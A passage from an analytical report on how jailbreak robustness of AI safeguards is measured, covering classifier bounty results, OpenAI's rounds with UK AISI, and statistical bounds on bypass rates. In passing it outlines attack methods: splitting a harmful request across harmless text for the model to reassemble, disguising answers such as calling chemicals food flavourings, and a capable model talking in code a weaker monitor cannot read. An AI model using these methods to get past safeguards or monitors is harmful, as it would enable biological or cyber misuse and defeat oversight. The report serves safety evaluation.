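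Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge, so it is a rare test of how attackers fare against a fixed target. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, and then four people did so in the last two. If the testers spread their effort evenly over the week, the Crow-AMSAA formula gives a β of about 3 or more, which would normally suggest that the safeguard was getting worse fast. The testers probably improved instead. They got immediate feedback from an automated grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, and on the third day Anthropic announced prizes of up to $20,000. Passing eight levels also takes time, so some of the delay was inevitable.

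### Four systems and 21 vulnerabilities

The best published record across versions comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who tested four systems in turn. The first used the older design, with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Testers got past it in two main ways. Some split a harmful request into pieces, scattered them through harmless text such as a set of computer functions, and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals food flavourings.

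To counter both kinds of attack, the second system used an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The third added a classifier that needs less compute, which checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the fourth, meant for production, the first check is a linear probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activations.

The paper's main measure is the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" per thousand queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, so it may fall short of a universal jailbreak. The published rates run from 0.0187 down to 0.0051 per thousand queries. The table gives them per million, with a separate upper bound for each system.

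| System | Model behind it | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million | 95% upper bound per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 29.7 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 27.9 |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 18.5 |
| Production | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 24.0 |

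The rates fall from top to bottom, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the production system as the most robust of the four. But its rate is based on a single vulnerability, and its upper bound of 24 per million is higher than the rate observed on the first system. If these two systems were equally easy to beat, a split at least this favourable to the production system would occur about 15% of the time. About 56,000 more queries without a vulnerability would have lowered the bound to 18.7 per million. The two-stage system has the lowest upper bound because testers attacked it nearly three times as often.

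The case for improvement is stronger if the last three systems count as one group, since all of them read the prompt and answer together. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries on those three, or 8.1 per million. If the old and new designs were equally vulnerable, the counts would favour the new design this much about 4.5% of the time. That figure is less reliable if the grouping was chosen after seeing the counts. There is no real sign of further improvement within the group. A single drop in the vulnerability rate at the exchange classifier fits the data at least as well as steady reliability growth does.

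Universal jailbreaks show a similar pattern. In the bounty programmes, testers found four on the first system, one on the second and none on the last two. Outside experts also found some on the third system, but an analyst can't add these to the count because the paper does not give the number of attempts they made.

### What the rules give for the production system

These counts are large enough to compare the rules on a real safeguard. The growth curve is fitted to the four systems in sequence, as one test of 1,688,000 queries with 21 vulnerabilities. Only each system's total is available, so the fit uses grouped data. It gives a β of about 0.54 and a current rate of 6.7 vulnerabilities per million queries.

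| Rule | Record used | 95% upper bound per million |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting | 1 in 198,000 | 24 |
| Pooling all four systems | 21 in 1,688,000 | 18 |
| Pooling the last three | 8 in 993,000 | 15 |
| Growth curve | All four, in order | about 13 |

Restarting is the only rule that leaves the bound above the first system's observed rate. The lower figures from the other three rules depend on the assumption that the production system is no worse than its predecessors or continued their trend, so they are not independent evidence that it is better. The curve is also uncertain, since a test of β = 1 (no growth) gives a p-value of almost exactly 0.05.

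Queries were not comparable across the tests, although all four rules treat them as if they were. Before testing the two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their marking schemes, stopped charging queries to testers' credits and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. Better-informed and better-paid testers should find more vulnerabilities, so the later systems may have improved more than the rates suggest. But the new reward scheme also paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, which could have reduced the number of vulnerabilities just above the threshold. Testers may also have sent more queries per idea because queries were free, which would lower the rate even if the safeguard had not changed.

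New questions alone could shift the results considerably. In the bounty programme for the prototype, testers got an answer to the hardest question in four reports and to the easiest in more than 30. If the four replacement questions were harder than the originals, the safeguard would look stronger.

The way the team counted queries may also favour strict safeguards. To exclude people using the programme for other purposes, they counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. A stricter classifier could push more users over that threshold and add their queries to the total. The rate would then fall even if the number of vulnerabilities stayed the same.

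Testing time is a poor substitute here. The paper gives total hours only for the production system, an estimated 1,736. It also reports that the quickest discovery on that system took 30 hours, longer than the quickest on any other. But that system had only one discovery, and the quickest of 13 on another system would usually take much less time even if both systems were equally hard to beat.

Counting vulnerabilities also treats them all as equally useful to an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of this type on Claude Opus 4, using a set of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. A patch would reduce the risk without reducing the count if it left attackers with only the kind of jailbreak that lowers accuracy more.

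### OpenAI's rounds with UK AISI

OpenAI's record is less suited to calculation, but it shows the cycle of attack and repair more directly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The institute's testers would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testers would start again. They could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers had produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports by the time GPT-5 came out in August.

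The first product from this process was ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. In its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI says that UK AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and patching. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to send the updated system back for further testing. At that point, no attempts to attack the final version had been published.

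According to the card, UK AISI ran its early tests on a different model, OpenAI o3, with an earlier set of safeguards, and the seven attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent too. Unlike most of the evolved attacks in Mitra's Gemma experiments, these expert-made attacks kept working after the model changed. A developer who restarted the failure count when the model changed would have discarded seven failures that still applied.

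OpenAI released GPT-5 with the same monitors as ChatGPT Agent, so it did not test them again and reprinted the old results in the GPT-5 system card. This amounts to pooling the old evidence at full weight, which is reasonable for an unchanged component as long as the new model's answers resemble the old one's. The reprinted results include a test on difficult examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The monitor caught 84% of the harmful examples. OpenAI does not give a separate figure for the old jailbreaks, so readers can't tell how well the repair worked.

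UK AISI found several ways past GPT-5's own training and one jailbreak that evaded every layer of the safeguard. OpenAI was still patching that jailbreak when it published the system card. The company added that anyone developing this attack in practice would have triggered many warnings and eventually lost their account.

The same card has the closest thing to a count of bypasses by failure mode. Testers on a platform run by the company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts to get information about biological weapons from GPT-5 and submitted 277 successful jailbreaks, which OpenAI sorted into six groups. OpenAI reviewed ten from each group and concluded that its monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 and that the other two were grading errors. If those 60 were a random sample, at most about 5% of the 277 would have got past the whole safeguard, or roughly 5 per 10,000 attempts.

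Hall's projection needs repeated bypasses from the same weakness, and 277 bypasses in six groups must include many repeats. The shrinkage factor θ is at least 0.978 however the bypasses divide among the groups. Patching all six weaknesses with a fix effectiveness factor of 0.7 would remove about 68% of the bypass rate, compared with nothing in the five-bypass example. This is almost certainly too optimistic, because testers who find a working method tend to use it again. The bypasses also got past only the model's own training, so the projection is weak evidence about the full safeguard.

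By 2026 the tests also covered cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

OpenAI expanded its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to security vendor Penligent's summary of the system card. Penligent also says that OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the reported attacks, and that UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

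| Product | What UK AISI found | OpenAI's response | Test of the patched version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Seven universal attacks in four rounds | Patched all seven | Planned at release |
| GPT-5, 2025 | One jailbreak past every layer | Patch under way at release | No result in the system card |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | A universal jailbreak in six hours | Several updates | UK AISI could not verify the final version |
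| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in every round | Mitigated the reported attacks | UK AISI expected to find similar attacks |

UK AISI's expectation for GPT-5.6 is in effect an estimate of how much its own discoveries had helped the safeguard. If the testers expect to find similar attacks soon after the patches, they think the patches blocked particular attack methods but left most of the underlying weakness in place.

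The rows do not form a growth record, because the first two concern biological misuse, the last two concern cyberattacks, and the models behind the safeguards changed each time. Counting successes also can't show improvement when the attackers always succeed, so any improvement would have to show up in how long they took.

In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI (2026) also carries results over between versions by treating most safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computation for each answer. It tests Pro separately where it judges that the extra computation could affect the risks or the safeguards needed. This resembles the impact analysis that nuclear regulators require, although OpenAI makes the judgement itself.

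### From ten minutes to seven hours

The most widely quoted figure for improvement in safeguards is based on the time needed to find a jailbreak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first and more than seven hours on the second. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. UK AISI has still found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

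The comparison consists of two search times, one for each system. Suppose an expert is equally likely to succeed in any minute of the search, so search times follow an exponential distribution. If both systems were equally hard to beat, there would be about a 2% chance that the second search took at least 42 times as long as the first. The 95% interval for the true ratio of average times runs from just over 1 to about 1,600. This is evidence of an improvement, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

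The experts' methods are better evidence than their times. A publicly known vulnerability was enough on the first system, and an attacker with no special skill could have copied that method. On the second system, the expert had to develop a new attack, and UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop something similar.

The two systems may not be versions of one safeguard. UK AISI does not name them or say that they came from the same developer, and it found large differences between developers at around the same time. If the systems came from different developers, the comparison shows that the best safeguards had improved, but it does not show what a patch does.

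Differences between kinds of request can be nearly as large as the reported improvement. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies on UK AISI's work, gives about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A developer who tested one version on biological misuse and the next on other harmful content could see a 30-fold drop, or a 30-fold rise if the order were reversed. The six hours that UK AISI spent on GPT-5.5 can't be used to extend the trend because that test concerned cyberattacks.

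UK AISI also found almost no relationship between how capable models are and how well they resist attack (R² = 0.097). This matters when a developer puts a better model behind an existing safeguard. Cunningham and colleagues considered a change of model unlikely to affect their comparison much, because earlier tests had suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. But UK AISI says a more capable model may be able to converse with an attacker in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't read. The safeguard could then become easier to beat without any change to its classifiers, and attempts made against the earlier model would not reveal this.

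### What developers leave out

A pooled estimate needs the number of attempts on each version. Cunningham and colleagues report it, but OpenAI does not in its 2025 accounts of the UK AISI rounds. Without that number, seven universal attacks in four rounds could mean one success in every hundred attempts or one in every hundred thousand. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing across three other campaigns but does not break the hours down by version.

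The published records also omit when bypasses and patches occurred. Cunningham and colleagues give only totals for each system, so an analyst can't tell whether the 13 vulnerabilities in the first system were found early or late, or whether anyone adjusted the classifiers during testing. OpenAI is more precise about a separate problem in ChatGPT Agent. US government testers found a way to take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A date for each patch would let an analyst assign every attempt to the right version.

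Counts by failure mode would be the most useful addition to the published record. Cunningham and colleagues describe the two families of attack that prompted them to build the exchange classifier, but not how many of the 13 vulnerabilities belonged to those families, or whether any of the eight later ones did. Suppose that ten of the 13 belonged to them and none of the eight did. At the old rate, these families would have produced about 14 vulnerabilities in the 993,000 later queries, so finding none would imply a fix effectiveness factor of at least about 0.79 (ignoring the uncertainty in the old rate). The team presumably has these counts, because someone had to read each report to decide on the payment.

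Results from after the last patch are the hardest to find, because developers patch until shortly before release and system cards describe the attacks that prompted the patches. OpenAI does describe checking a repair, but it says it tested its improved monitors on the same set of UK AISI jailbreaks it had used to improve them. As in the replay experiments, success against those attacks is weak evidence of success against new ones.

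OpenAI says that its public system card for ChatGPT Agent summarises an internal report and omits information that could help attackers. It is reasonable to withhold descriptions of working jailbreaks for this reason. But the number of attempts on each version and the date of each patch would be of little use to an attacker, and nobody outside the company can calculate a bypass rate without them.
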